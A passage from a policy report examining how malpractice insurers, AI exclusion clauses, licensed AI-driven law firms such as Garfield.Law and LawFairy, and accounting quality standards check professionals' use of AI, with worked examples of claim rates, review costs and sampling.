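Insurers divide law firms by size. Baker and Swedloff expected insurers to take a "cookie-cutter approach" to the smallest firms, because each premium is too small to pay for individual attention. Some insurers won't cover solo practitioners. Those that do usually offer a standard contract that the lawyer can accept or reject.

Claims history doesn't help insurers much either in telling careful solo practitioners from careless ones. Suppose a careful lawyer has a 4 percent chance of a claim each year and a careless one has an 8 percent chance. After five years, 82 percent of careful solo practitioners and 66 percent of careless ones will have had no claims. A firm of 500 lawyers would expect 20 claims a year if they were careful and 40 if they weren't, so its insurer would soon notice the difference. A solo practitioner's premium will therefore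 depend mostly on things the insurer can see, such as location and area of law.

The insurer could inspect the work instead. If a solo practitioner pays a premium of $3,000 a year and an auditor spends ten hours at $100 an hour looking up citations in a sample of briefs, the audit costs $1,000, a third of the premium. The same audit would be a very small share of the budget for a large firm.

According to Garczynski, many underwriters (the people who decide whom to insure and at what price) ask firms extra questions about AI even where the formal application doesn't yet cover it. She deals mainly with insurers of large firms, where an underwriter has time for a conversation. A solo practitioner who fills in a standard form may be asked only the questions printed on it, and it's unclear how many small-firm forms mention AI. Adding a question would be easy, but as the Sullivan & Cromwell case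 showed, insurers may learn little from a truthful yes.

An insurer would learn more by asking for something the lawyer can't produce without doing the check, such as the dated log from a citation-checking program. It could make the log a condition of cover, but then a lawyer who skipped the program once might lose cover for the brief that harmed a client. Charging a lower premium to lawyers who supply logs might be better.

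### The 2026 claims survey

The best recent evidence on claims is EPIC's 16th annual survey, published in 2026, for which Garczynski polled senior claims executives at 13 insurers. Seven said AI-related malpractice claims had increased over the past year, and eight reported more frequent claims of all kinds. Garczynski told Snape that in earlier years underwriters had worried about AI and asked firms about it but hadn't seen claims involving it.

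The survey included only thirteen insurers, but together they cover more than 80 percent of the Am Law 200, the 200 US law firms with the highest revenue. The results therefore represent large firms well, but they are a poor guide to solo practitioners. A larger problem is that the survey counts insurers rather than claims, so an insurer whose AI claims rose from none to one counts the same as one whose claims rose from ten to a hundred.

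AI-related claims could also rise because more lawyers use AI, even if it doesn't make them more negligent. Snape cites an industry report in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI for work rose from 31 to 69 percent in a year. If claims occurred at a constant rate among users, that growth alone would more than double the number involving AI. Some of those claims would have happened anyway, because lawyers made mistakes before they had AI. An insurer could separate the effect of wider use from any increase in negligence by comparing claims per lawyer at firms that use AI heavily with those at similar firms that don't.

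The general rise in claims is also uncertain. *Legal Professional Liability Insurers Continue Growth Amid Emerging Risks* reports that AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, found claim frequency relatively stable. AM Best may have used earlier data or a different group of insurers.

The survey is more useful for showing where lawyers' costly mistakes occur. *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that ten of the 13 insurers named trusts and estates among the three practice areas that produce the most claims. The insurers had 15 claims of $100 million or more, and only one appears to have involved litigation. The largest losses mostly came from business deals.

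Charlotin's database doesn't cover work such as wills and contracts. Insurers are among the few outsiders who learn when one of these documents is faulty, so their files could fill a large gap in the evidence. Insurers would have to record whether AI produced the error and whether anyone had reviewed the draft. Even then, the files would miss errors that clients never discover.

### AI exclusions

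An insurer that can't judge how carefully a lawyer uses AI can also refuse to cover that use. Such exclusions are uncommon so far in lawyers' policies. In IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, broker Sean Burke says the vast majority of these policies have no express AI exclusion. Insurance Insider US reported in May 2026 that exclusions weren't widespread, but that brokers had seen some sweeping ones on lawyers' policies and expected more.

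National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the "absolute" exclusion that Berkley intended for several products, including errors and omissions insurance. The exclusion removes cover for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. Its examples include inadequate AI policies or training, and failure to detect content that a third party created with AI.

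Those examples extend the exclusion to failures of supervision. If an associate's AI-drafted contract harms a client who then sues the firm for poor training, the exclusion applies to that claim as well as to one about the contract. It could also apply to a firm that had banned AI but, like K&L Gates in *Lacey*, failed to notice invented material in another firm's draft.

Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Read literally, that definition might include the software that ranks results in an ordinary legal database. Hamilton's exclusion is limited to generative AI, but it requires a looser connection between the technology and the claim. According to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, it applies to claims "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" generative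 AI.

### What "arising out of" does to a negligence claim

Suppose a client names four relatives who should inherit, but the client's solo lawyer writes down only three and has an AI model turn the notes into a will. The fourth relative sues. The mistake was the lawyer's, since the model copied the notes correctly. An ordinary policy would treat this as a routine negligence claim, but if the policy excludes claims arising out of AI, the insurer can point out that AI wrote the defective document.

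The lawyer would probably still have cover if a court required AI to have caused the loss, but would have none if any connection to AI were enough. The broader reading would exclude mistakes that have nothing to do with the risks of AI, and as lawyers come to use AI in most of their work, it would remove most of their cover. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives a similar example about general liability insurance, in which a builder uses AI for one estimate and could lose cover for a later claim about the project.

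Policyholder Pulse, a blog that takes the policyholders' side, expects courts to resist the broadest reading of AI exclusions. Courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly and against the insurer, and they have refused to let an exclusion "swallow" the cover that a policy promises. If a lawsuit combines an AI error with an unrelated one, such as a missed deadline, the insurer generally has to defend the whole case. These principles are established, but judges haven't yet settled how they apply to AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes the disputes as still to come. A solo practitioner may not be able to afford to sue an insurer to get a ruling.

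Insurers have legitimate reasons to be cautious. Lyons explains that they have little loss history to help them set prices, and that AI can turn an isolated error into thousands of identical claims. For example, a popular model that gets a tax rule wrong could mislead the clients of many lawyers at once, rather than just one lawyer's clients, and the same insurer might cover all of those lawyers.

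But an insurer that excludes AI has less reason to supervise its use. Baker and Swedloff make this point about guns, where policies exclude most of the liability, so insurers do little to prevent shootings. They also note that an exclusion can make lawyers more careful, because they then bear the risk alone. That should work on a firm with plenty of money, but it works less well on a solo practitioner who knows they couldn't pay a large claim.

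Large firms may also be able to avoid these clauses. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* advises companies that they can often negotiate policy terms, but that success may depend on how important they are to the insurer. No solo practitioner is that important, so if AI exclusions spread through lawyers' policies, they will probably stay longest in the policies of lawyers who have nobody to check their work.

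### Policies that don't mention AI

A policy without an AI exclusion doesn't guarantee cover either. Mark Bassingthwaighte is the risk manager at ALPS, which insures solo and small firms. In *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI*, he says lawyers' policies typically don't exclude AI claims but cover only "professional services". An insurer could argue that a lawyer who blindly accepted AI output had provided no professional service, or had acted intentionally, and most policies exclude intentional acts.

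The argument about professional services seems weak. Advising a client is a professional service even if the lawyer does it badly, and insurance against negligence would be worth little if carelessness cancelled it. Choosing not to check a draft also differs from intending to harm the client. Still, the warning comes from someone who works for an insurer, and even a weak argument can delay payment. A lawyer can reduce the risk by keeping a record of what they checked.

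Some companies now sell separate cover for AI errors. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes plans by one of them, Testudo, to cover clients' financial losses from negligent AI output. One selling point is that Testudo won't carry out invasive, time-consuming audits, so the product would do more to compensate clients than to supervise anyone's work.

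### Why Verisk's forms are not malpractice exclusions

Reports that insurers are retreating from AI often refer to three generative AI exclusion forms from Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard wording that many US insurers use. The forms took effect in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of them. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage from products and completed work.

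All three modify general liability insurance, which pays if, for example, a visitor trips in a lawyer's office. A client who loses money because of bad legal advice has suffered no bodily injury or property damage, and would claim on the lawyer's professional liability policy. A law firm could have CG 40 47 on its general policy and still be fully covered for AI errors in its legal work.

Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state records of filings for generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. These numbers don't measure how many professionals have lost malpractice cover. Most of the records concern lines of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly carry, which include errors and omissions cover but also several kinds of general business insurance. An insurer that files in 40 states creates at least 40 records,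 and filing a form doesn't oblige the insurer to add it to any policy.

### Where lawyers must have insurance

None of these methods works on a lawyer who has no insurer. When Baker and Swedloff wrote, Oregon was the only US state that required all practising lawyers to have malpractice insurance, and nearly half the states required firms to disclose whether they had it. Since 2018, Idaho has required lawyers who represent private clients to have cover of at least $100,000 per claim.

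Because Oregon's lawyers must buy their basic cover from the Professional Liability Fund, a state body, the fund can't improve standards by turning away careless lawyers. But it can reach every solo practitioner in private practice, and it offers them free, confidential advice on running an office. It also receives claims from the whole profession, so it would be a good place to find out whether AI users who work alone have more claims than those with colleagues.

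In England and Wales, solicitors' firms, including sole practices, must buy insurance on minimum terms set by the Solicitors Regulation Authority. Those terms limit which exclusions an insurer can use against a client's claim. An insurer therefore couldn't simply add Berkley's wording to the compulsory cover, although it could raise the premium or decline to offer a policy. The limits protect clients and keep insurers interested in how firms use AI, but a sole practitioner whom no insurer will accept has to close.

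Elsewhere in the United States, many solo lawyers have no malpractice insurance. There seems to be no complete national count, but in Illinois, around 2017, about 40 percent of solo practitioners told the state's disciplinary agency that they were uninsured. If that share held nationally, roughly one in five lawyers in private practice would be an uninsured solo practitioner, though this estimate is shaky because it relies on one state's figure from nearly a decade ago.

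Illinois then required uninsured lawyers in private practice to complete an online self-assessment of how they run their offices, much like the form in New South Wales. These lawyers now at least have to answer questions about their procedures, but the requirement doesn't provide any money to compensate a harmed client.

### Doctors and accountants

Doctors' insurers have less reason than lawyers' insurers to prevent errors. According to Baker and Swedloff, few negligent medical injuries lead to a claim, so preventing an injury usually doesn't prevent a claim. If one injury in 30 produced a claim, an insurer would have to prevent 30 injuries, on average, to avoid one claim. Doctors also tend to prefer insurers that defend their independence over those that tell them how to practise. Brokers told Insurance Insider US that they had seen broad AI exclusions on medical facilities' policies, which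 matters to a doctor who relies on the facility's cover.

There is less evidence about accountants. Berkley designed its exclusion for errors and omissions insurance, among other products. Accountants commonly buy this insurance, so similar wording could affect a sole practitioner who prepares tax returns with AI. In the neighbouring field of financial services, one underwriter had not yet seen exclusions. Insurers there were still asking whether clients used AI only internally or in work that reached customers. Accountants' insurers could sensibly ask the same question.

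### Who bears the loss

When a lawyer relies on a faulty AI product, the company that made it seldom pays. Insurance Insider US reports, citing Testudo, that injured clients are not naming legal AI vendors in negligence cases because the vendors' contracts pass liability to the law firm. Testudo sells insurance to businesses that use AI, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim fits the publisher's disclaimer in *Hill v. Workday*.

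Such a contract binds the lawyer, not the client. The client could try to sue the vendor directly, but would usually find it easier to sue the lawyer, who plainly owed the client a duty of care. The lawyer's insurer may pay and then want to recover the money from the vendor, but it generally has only the lawyer's rights, and the lawyer gave up most of those in the contract.

Suppose the error costs a client $200,000 and the vendor's contract excludes all liability. Suppose also that the lawyer's policy has a $5,000 deductible and enough cover for the rest, and that the lawyer could raise at most $50,000 without insurance.

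| Lawyer's insurance | Insurer pays | Lawyer pays | Client loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy covers the AI error | $195,000 | $5,000 | Nothing |
| AI exclusion applies | Nothing | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| No policy | Nothing | $50,000 | $150,000 |

When an AI exclusion applies to a claim, the lawyer and the client are no better protected than if the lawyer had never bought insurance. The client may not know about the exclusion, so a state that requires lawyers to disclose whether they have insurance could also require them to disclose AI exclusions. Regulators can go further with companies that need a licence by making adequate cover a condition of it.

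Lawyers' policies usually exclude fines, penalties and sanctions from the damages they cover, though some help with the cost of answering a disciplinary complaint. A lawyer would normally have to pay a court fine like Mostafavi's $10,000 personally. This is probably for the best, because a fine paid by an insurer would do little to deter the lawyer. The largest fine Testudo had recorded by May 2026 was $110,000, which is enough to close many solo practices.

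If the sanction also harms the client, as when the judge in *Flycatcher* entered a default judgment, the client may have an ordinary malpractice claim that the policy does cover. But most policies exclude intentional and fraudulent acts. A lawyer who cites a fake case by mistake and then lies about it gives the insurer a reason to refuse payment, at least for harm the lie caused. The client may then have to recover the money from the lawyer.

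## Law firms and platforms that deliver legal work through AI

England has begun to license law firms in which software does most of the work, and requires them to carry insurance. The firms are new and small, but each had to decide who would check the software's work, so they are the closest thing to a field trial of supervision without a conventional firm.

### How Garfield pursues a debt

Garfield.Law recovers unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Philip Young, a former City of London litigator, founded it with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. The SRA took eight months to approve the firm, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. It granted the licence in March 2025 and announced it in May.

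A customer uploads an unpaid invoice and any written contract to Garfield. The software checks that the debt isn't too old to claim and looks at company records to see whether the debtor is solvent. The customer then chooses a "polite chaser" for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50, reviews the facts in the draft and approves it. If the debtor still doesn't pay, Garfield can draft and issue a claim, apply for judgment if the debtor ignores it, or respond to a defence and prepare the papers for trial. Some customers have tried to bring other kinds of claim, but Young says on Garfield AI's podcast, *Litigating AI*, that the software rejects them.

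Young explains in Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that a language model does some of the drafting, but a conventional program that follows fixed rules has overall control. The SRA relied on further safeguards. The system can't propose case law, and it takes a step only after the client approves it. Named solicitors are accountable for all its outputs, the firm must carry insurance, and claims received closer attention during the launch.

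The ban on case law prevents fabricated citations without relying on a reader to spot them. The ban limits Garfield only slightly, because few small debt claims depend on precedent, but most litigators couldn't work without case law. Pinsent Masons, a large firm, referred itself to the SRA in 2026 after it misled the High Court on the basis of AI search results, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. A draft without citations can still misstate a sum or leave out an important contract term.

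Client approval is a good check on facts. A plumber knows whether he fitted the boiler, but he probably can't tell whether the draft makes the right legal claim. The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reports that Garfield says on its website that it gives no advice on the merits of a case. A customer could therefore approve a factually accurate letter about a claim that a solicitor would have advised dropping.

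It is also unclear how binding the limits are. Garfield's entry in the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* shows only general conditions, none about AI, case law or small debts, and the licence also covers probate. The SRA may have imposed the limits in private correspondence, but a customer can't tell from the register whether Garfield would need permission to drop them.

### Who reads Garfield's documents

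At launch, Young read every document himself. He planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results, and the Law Gazette observed that he couldn't keep reading everything if the service became popular. He was still checking every document after the first *Mazur* ruling in 2025, and told Legal Futures that he would recruit more solicitors if he couldn't keep up. In April 2026, Thomas reported that a lawyer checked documents created by language models before they were sent, so Garfield doesn't seem to have moved to sampling by then, at least for those documents.

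So far, the firm has few enough claims that people could check every document. Customers had started more than 600 claims in just over a year, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. If each claim produced five documents and each document took five minutes to read, checking 600 claims would take 250 hours. Checking 60,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for 15 full-time solicitors.

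Garfield could hire 15 solicitors if it had a hundred times the customers, so price may be a bigger obstacle than volume to having a solicitor read each letter. If a solicitor costs the firm £60 an hour, five minutes of reading costs £5, which is two-thirds of the fee for a letter before action and more than the fee for a chaser. Fees from the more expensive court stages might subsidise this, but most claims never reach them, since Young says 70 to 80 percent of letters before action lead to payment or another resolution.

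Young has also begun to doubt that the check is useful. He told Thomas that lawyers rarely change what Garfield produces, and that the human reviewer may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". Reviewers can do harm, as in *Johnson v. Dunn*, where the reviewer added the fake citations. A firm can prevent this, however, by letting reviewers reject a draft but not rewrite it.

Rare corrections are also weak evidence of accuracy unless Garfield tests its reviewers with planted errors. Young says the firm tracks the quality of its output mathematically, but it doesn't seem to have published an error rate.

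Young has several roles that a larger firm would normally divide. He is the chief executive and, according to Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*, the compliance officer for both legal practice and finance. At launch he was also the only person reviewing the drafts. He didn't write them, so he was more independent of them than a solo practitioner is of their own work. But the person who approved a bad letter would also be the officer responsible for the firm's compliance. The team included other solicitors, so Garfield could have given one of these jobs to someone else.

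### A court win and a television test

In 2026, a Garfield customer won at trial for the first time. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees from a client, who counterclaimed. Garfield produced the court papers, including four witness statements, and instructed a junior barrister to represent her. After a three-hour hearing, the judge awarded her the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

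Young takes it as a compliment that neither the judge nor the other side's lawyers commented on the papers. Their silence is some evidence that the papers were good enough to use. But the judgment is unreported, and the barrister said the case centred on an oral agreement, so the result may have depended more on whom the judge believed than on the drafting. One win also can't show how often Garfield makes mistakes.

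Garfield did less well in a test for a Channel 4 documentary, in which it and a trainee solicitor each prepared court papers for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and would have charged £1,080 including tax, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120. The trainee's supervisor, who didn't know which papers were whose, preferred the trainee's because they contained more information. She called Garfield's "a good attempt" but thought a judge would have to ask quite a few questions. The builder said he would still choose the AI because of the price.

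This was also only one case, but it suggests that Garfield's weakness may be omissions, which neither a customer nor a quick reviewer is likely to notice.

### LawFairy tests its rules instead of reading each report

LawFairy, which the SRA authorised in February 2026, assesses whether people qualify for British visas, settlement or citizenship and charges £149 for a report. Raj Panasar, a former partner at large law firms, translated the immigration rules into a program that asks for facts and follows set paths to an answer. In Artificial Lawyer's *LawFairy ‘Technology-Only Law Firm’ Gets Regulatory Approval* (2026), he says that the same facts always give the same result, and that users can trace each result to the rule behind it.

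According to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, Panasar says the system doesn't need ongoing supervision because he and others, including immigration lawyers, tested it thousands of times. He found that the SRA and insurers became comfortable once they understood they could audit its decisions.

This argument is much stronger for fixed rules than for a language model, which may answer correctly a thousand times and then invent something. But twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million combinations of answers, so 5,000 tests would cover only about half of one percent of them. Testers don't need to try every combination, because most answers don't affect each other, but they need to know which ones do. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association group on AI, warned in Thomas's article that such a system may fail to recognise that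 an exception applies.

Panasar also updates the program when the law changes, and a mistake in an update would affect every later customer with the same facts. The SRA's fictional firm with the outdated lease template repeated this kind of error for more than five years. Someone other than Panasar should test every update, even if nobody needs to read every LawFairy report.

In November 2026, LawFairy announced its first completed case for a consumer. Rose (2026), in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, describes a Swiss man whose immigration adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. LawFairy identified the correct category and referred him to a solicitor, who found further problems and took the application through to approval. The account comes from the company, but it is a fair illustration of a program correcting a human adviser's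 mistake and a solicitor handling the issues that still needed judgement.

LawFairy now covers more than 70 immigration and nationality routes. It uses generative AI in its interface but not to reach legal conclusions. If the interface ever interprets what users write, it could pass incorrect facts to a program that applies the rules correctly.

### Conclusive Legal keeps the solicitor

Conclusive Legal, which launched on 24 November 2026, is closer to an ordinary small firm. Its founder, Jessica Fitzgerald, describes the AI as a junior lawyer that writes first drafts, and says nothing leaves the firm until a solicitor has checked it. According to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026), Conclusive's letters before action start at £795, including a 30-minute call. That is more than 100 times what Garfield charges, though Conclusive handles larger and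 more complicated disputes. The higher price can cover a few hours of a solicitor's time on each letter.

Fitzgerald says there is "no room" for hallucinations because the AI draws only on trusted sources. That seems too confident, since commercial research tools that also retrieve real sources have given false or unsupported answers. She also reports that the system found 151 of 152 issues planted in a document. That would be an excellent result, but this was the company's own test, and she doesn't say how many false alarms the system raised. The test also measured how well the AI reviews a document, not how well the solicitor catches the AI's mistakes, which is what clients depend on.

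### Services outside the regulator's reach

A company in England can sell legal help without a licence if it avoids the six activities that the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves for authorised people: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain documents about property and court proceedings, probate work, notarial work and administering oaths. Anyone can give general legal advice or write a letter for someone. The boundary depends on the type of task and has little to do with the risk to the customer. For example, a customer can lose a claim because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline, just as they can if a solicitor fills in the claim form badly.

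Several unregulated services help people with employment disputes, partly because parties in an employment tribunal don't need a lawyer to represent them. Valla has helped 12,000 people bring their own tribunal claims, according to Legal Futures' *Employment law platform raises £2m to expand use of GenAI*. Its AI produces a "hunch" about what a user's claim is really about and passes it to a coach, who is a solicitor or an HR professional. Contend's AI assistant explains users' rights and options and helps them prepare documents.

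*Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026) reported on 4 December that the UK government had praised both companies, along with LawFairy and a divorce service called amicable, as examples of AI that improves access to justice. The praise came in a response to a parliamentary committee. The list includes both regulated and unregulated services, so the praise doesn't mean users would have any protection if something went wrong.

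| Service | Legal work | Regulated by the SRA | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfield | Small debts | Yes | The client, then a lawyer for AI-drafted documents |
| LawFairy | Immigration | Yes | Lawyers tested the rules; no routine check of each report |
| Conclusive Legal | Civil and commercial disputes | Yes | A solicitor |
| Valla | Employment claims | No | The user, with help from coaches |
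| Contend | Legal rights and documents | No | The user, unless the company chooses to add a reviewer |

Users of an unregulated service can still sue it for breach of contract or under consumer law. But they usually can't go to the Legal Ombudsman, a free service for complaints about regulated lawyers. They also have no claim on the SRA's compensation fund, and the company doesn't have to carry insurance. A solicitor who works as a coach must still follow professional conduct rules, but those rules don't bind the company.

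Grapple Law, another employment service, drafts tribunal claims and states on its website that it is unregulated and has no professional indemnity insurance. *I'm Not Represented — I Just Used an App* (McIlveen, 2026), a guide for employers' lawyers, explains that a claimant who uses Grapple counts as someone without a lawyer. Grapple's founder, the solicitor Alex Monaco, told Legal Futures (*Solicitor launches AI-only consumer law business*) that there seemed little point in regulating a business without lawyers, because regulators "aren't designed to regulate software". The SRA had already licensed Garfield by then, so it was clearly willing to try.

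### Arizona licenses the firm

Arizona has allowed alternative business structures since 2021. Each firm needs its own licence and a compliance attorney, who is responsible for seeing that it follows the rules. Matt Freund, who runs ClaimsHero, a licensed firm, lists other duties in Bloomberg Government's *Nonlawyer-Owned Firms Fill Consumer Justice Gaps Left by Big Law* (2026). Firms must undergo audits twice a year, renew their licences every two years, get approval for the people who control them, and have policies that protect their lawyers' independence.

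Freund argues that this makes these firms more accountable than traditional ones. If one lawyer in a traditional firm breaks the rules, the others can usually keep practising, whereas an Arizona firm could lose its licence, which should give its owners a strong reason to supervise. But New York and New Jersey also had powers over firms and hardly used them, so the effect depends largely on whether Arizona acts on its audit findings.

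A 2025 Stanford Law School study found "de minimis evidence of consumer harm" from the Arizona firms, according to Freund. That is encouraging, but the study may have missed some harm. It also found that 85 percent of the firms intended to serve individual consumers. It would be more useful to know how many they had served and how well.

In March 2026, Arizona updated its criteria for applicants, which Freund says was a response to industry feedback. The state's Judicial Council also approved limits on what the firms can do outside Arizona. The state bar objected that the new rules weren't strict enough (Rippetoe, 2026, *Ariz. Judicial Council OKs ABS Rules Despite Bar Concerns*). The bar has reason to worry about work in other states, because an Arizona compliance attorney may not know another state's law well enough to notice a mistake, and a client in that state might not know which regulator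 to contact.

### Utah's complaints and the ban on unlicensed practice

In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a sandbox that lets approved companies try services the usual rules forbid, including legal help from people or software without a law licence. Participants had to report regularly on their services and the complaints they received. The programme's early reports recorded few complaints of harm for the number of services provided.

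This is better evidence than most states have, because it includes the number of services as well as complaints, but the complaint rate could be low even if many customers were harmed. Suppose 1 percent of 50,000 services harm the customer, and one harmed customer in 50 notices and complains. The state would receive ten complaints about 500 harmful services, or one for every 5,000 services provided. A regulator could measure harm more reliably by asking independent lawyers to review a random sample of finished work.

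Elsewhere in the United States, the main restriction on platforms is the ban on practising law without a licence. States define legal practice differently, but a company is generally safer selling blank forms than telling customers how the law applies to their situation. In 1999, a federal court in Texas held that a program called Quicken Family Lawyer broke the ban by helping users fill in legal documents. The state legislature soon exempted such software as long as it carries a clear warning that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

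The warning does not make the documents more accurate. North Carolina did better with a 2016 law on websites that sell legal documents. It requires a lawyer licensed in the state to review each blank template, and it bars the company from disclaiming liability to the customer. One careful review can protect thousands of people. The rule is harder to apply to a language model that writes a new document for each customer, because there is no template for the lawyer to review.

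Consumer law can apply to companies that the licensing rules don't cover. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The commission alleged that the company hadn't tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The order gives platforms a reason to test their services before advertising them, though companies that make weaker claims need less evidence to support them.

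### One accountable firm, thousands of matters

The best argument for licensing platforms is that it makes one firm accountable for a system the regulator can inspect. The SRA can ask Garfield for its logs, or run a set of invented debts through the software and check the letters. This would be much harder with 600 people who each asked a general chatbot to write a letter. The Law Society of Scotland's *Authorising the algorithm* describes Garfield as "a system built not around lawyers but around law itself". If the system has a fault, the firm can fix it for everyone at once.

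One named lawyer can't personally follow every case at a firm as large as ClaimsHero, which says it has represented more than 100,000 clients. If its compliance attorney spent one minute on each client, that would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. The firm has other attorneys, but a compliance attorney in that position has to supervise the process rather than each case.

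Whether checking a sample is good enough depends on the kind of error. Suppose a platform sends out 3,000 documents a year, of which 30 contain a mistake, and a solicitor reads a random 300 carefully enough to spot every mistake in them. The solicitor has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If all 30 come from the same faulty rule, the firm can then search for the other documents that used the rule and correct them. If a language model made 30 unrelated mistakes, the solicitor would probably find about three and miss the rest.

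Sampling therefore suits LawFairy's engine better than it suits letters written by a language model. Garfield uses both kinds of software, so it could reasonably sample the standard parts of its documents and have a lawyer continue to read the passages the model writes, especially in defended claims. Young says only about 2 to 5 percent of claims are defended, so the lawyer's review might remain affordable.

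A named solicitor can be responsible for an AI system without having read its output, and the client can claim on the firm's insurance if the work goes wrong. Lund doubts that complaints procedures are ready for cases in which no individual lawyer exercised any judgement. An ombudsman would have no adviser to question about a LawFairy report, but could ask to see which rules produced it. Those rules may be easier to assess than a lawyer's memory of a phone call two years earlier.

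### When the alternative is no lawyer

Many of these services' customers would never have hired a lawyer. Young says that Taquidir couldn't afford one, and that "Without Garfield, this case would not have existed." Garfield's figures support this. The £500,000 it says it has recovered or resolved averages about £830 per claim started, less than the £1,080 that the trainee's court papers would have cost in the television test. Without an AI-drafted letter, many creditors would write off small debts.

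Some people use AI for legal claims without a legal platform. Rose (2026) reported in *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* that an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training won a claim against the energy company SSE over a defunct electricity meter. People who use AI and lose rarely make the news, so his success isn't evidence of how others do. Still, strict rules for platforms could push people towards a general chatbot, where they would have no lawyer and no insurance.

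This is a strong reason to accept a lighter check than a large firm would give its best client, but it has limits. In 2025, lawyers made up about two-fifths of Garfield's users, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*, and the rest included large companies. The lawyers and large companies had other options. Bad advice can also be worse than none if it persuades someone to reject a fair settlement or give up a good claim.

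The argument also leaves out the harm to people who receive the letters, though Young thinks they benefit from properly presented claims. A £7.50 letter is cheap enough to send over a doubtful debt, and some people will pay just to avoid court. Others will ignore the claim and lose by default, and the Los Angeles audit showed that courts sometimes grant such judgments when they shouldn't. A regulator that wants to know whether cheap claims improve access to justice should sample those default judgments as well as ask claimants whether they are satisfied.

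The lack of a lawyer is a much weaker excuse for having no insurance or complaints process. Someone who can only afford a £7.50 letter would also struggle to absorb the loss if it goes wrong. Garfield sells its letters at that price and carries compulsory insurance, so basic protection doesn't seem to make the service unaffordable, at least for small debts.

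## Accounting: audit rules, inspections and refunded reports

A company chooses and pays its auditor, but auditors write their reports mostly for investors and lenders, who rely on them without seeing the working papers. After the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 to oversee the audits of listed companies. Firms must register with it and issue audit reports in their own name, so the rules apply to the firm as well as to the partner in charge. The PCAOB also inspects firms without waiting for a complaint, every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies and at least every three years otherwise.

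Firm-level regulation is more formal in accounting than in law or medicine, but it covers only audits and a few related services. Much of what accountants sell falls outside it.

### Two reviews before the report goes out

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the partner in charge of an audit is responsible for supervising everyone who works on it. Before the firm releases the report, someone must review whether the team did the work and documented it, and whether the results support the conclusions. The partner can delegate much of this, but must personally read enough of the file to judge the significant findings. Rule 5.1 for lawyers requires only reasonable efforts, and whether supervisors read drafts is mostly a matter of custom.

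The amount of supervision each team member needs depends partly on their knowledge and skill, a criterion that is harder to apply to software. Suppose a junior auditor asks an AI model to summarise 200 leases and puts the summary in the file. The partner supervises the junior, not the model, and a tidy summary is poor evidence that the junior opened any of the leases.

AS 1220 requires approval from a second reviewer, who must know enough to have led the audit. Anyone who led it in either of the previous two years normally cannot review it. PCAOB rules exempt some small firms from that waiting period, but not from the review itself. A sole practitioner who audits a listed company therefore has to bring in an outside reviewer, a requirement with no close equivalent for solo lawyers.

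The second reviewer evaluates the team's most important judgements, such as how it responded to the risk of fraud, but does not repeat all of its tests. An invented figure in a minor working paper could get past both reviews.

The AICPA, the professional body for US certified public accountants, sets different rules for audits of private companies. Its standard *A Firm's System of Quality Management* (2022), known as SQMS 1, requires a second review only where the law does or where the firm decides that the risks justify one. A sole practitioner who audits a family business can decide that the risks don't justify a second review.

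### A quality system for one person

SQMS 1 also requires each firm to work out what could go wrong in its work, design procedures to prevent it, and check that they work. Firms had to have this system in place by 15 December 2025 and must complete their first yearly evaluation of it within the following year. The standard draws on an international one, ISQM 1, which took effect in December 2022. The *Quality Management Series*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), points out that a "firm" under ISQM 1 includes a sole practitioner.

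The equivalent for listed-company audits has taken longer. The PCAOB adopted *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* in May 2024, to take effect in December 2025. In August 2025 it postponed the standard by a year (PCAOB, 2025). It amended the standard in September 2026 (PCAOB, 2026), and the Securities and Exchange Commission approved the changes on 2 November, according to Bramwell (2026) in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*. The standard takes effect on 15 December 2026.

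QC 1000 applies to AI through its provisions on technology. A firm that buys a tool from another company must understand how that company develops and maintains it, and adapt the tool where necessary. The firm also needs policies to keep its technology reliable. A large firm can send its supplier a questionnaire and refuse to buy if the answers are unsatisfactory. A sole practitioner with a chatbot subscription has much less leverage, and may not know when the developer has changed the model.

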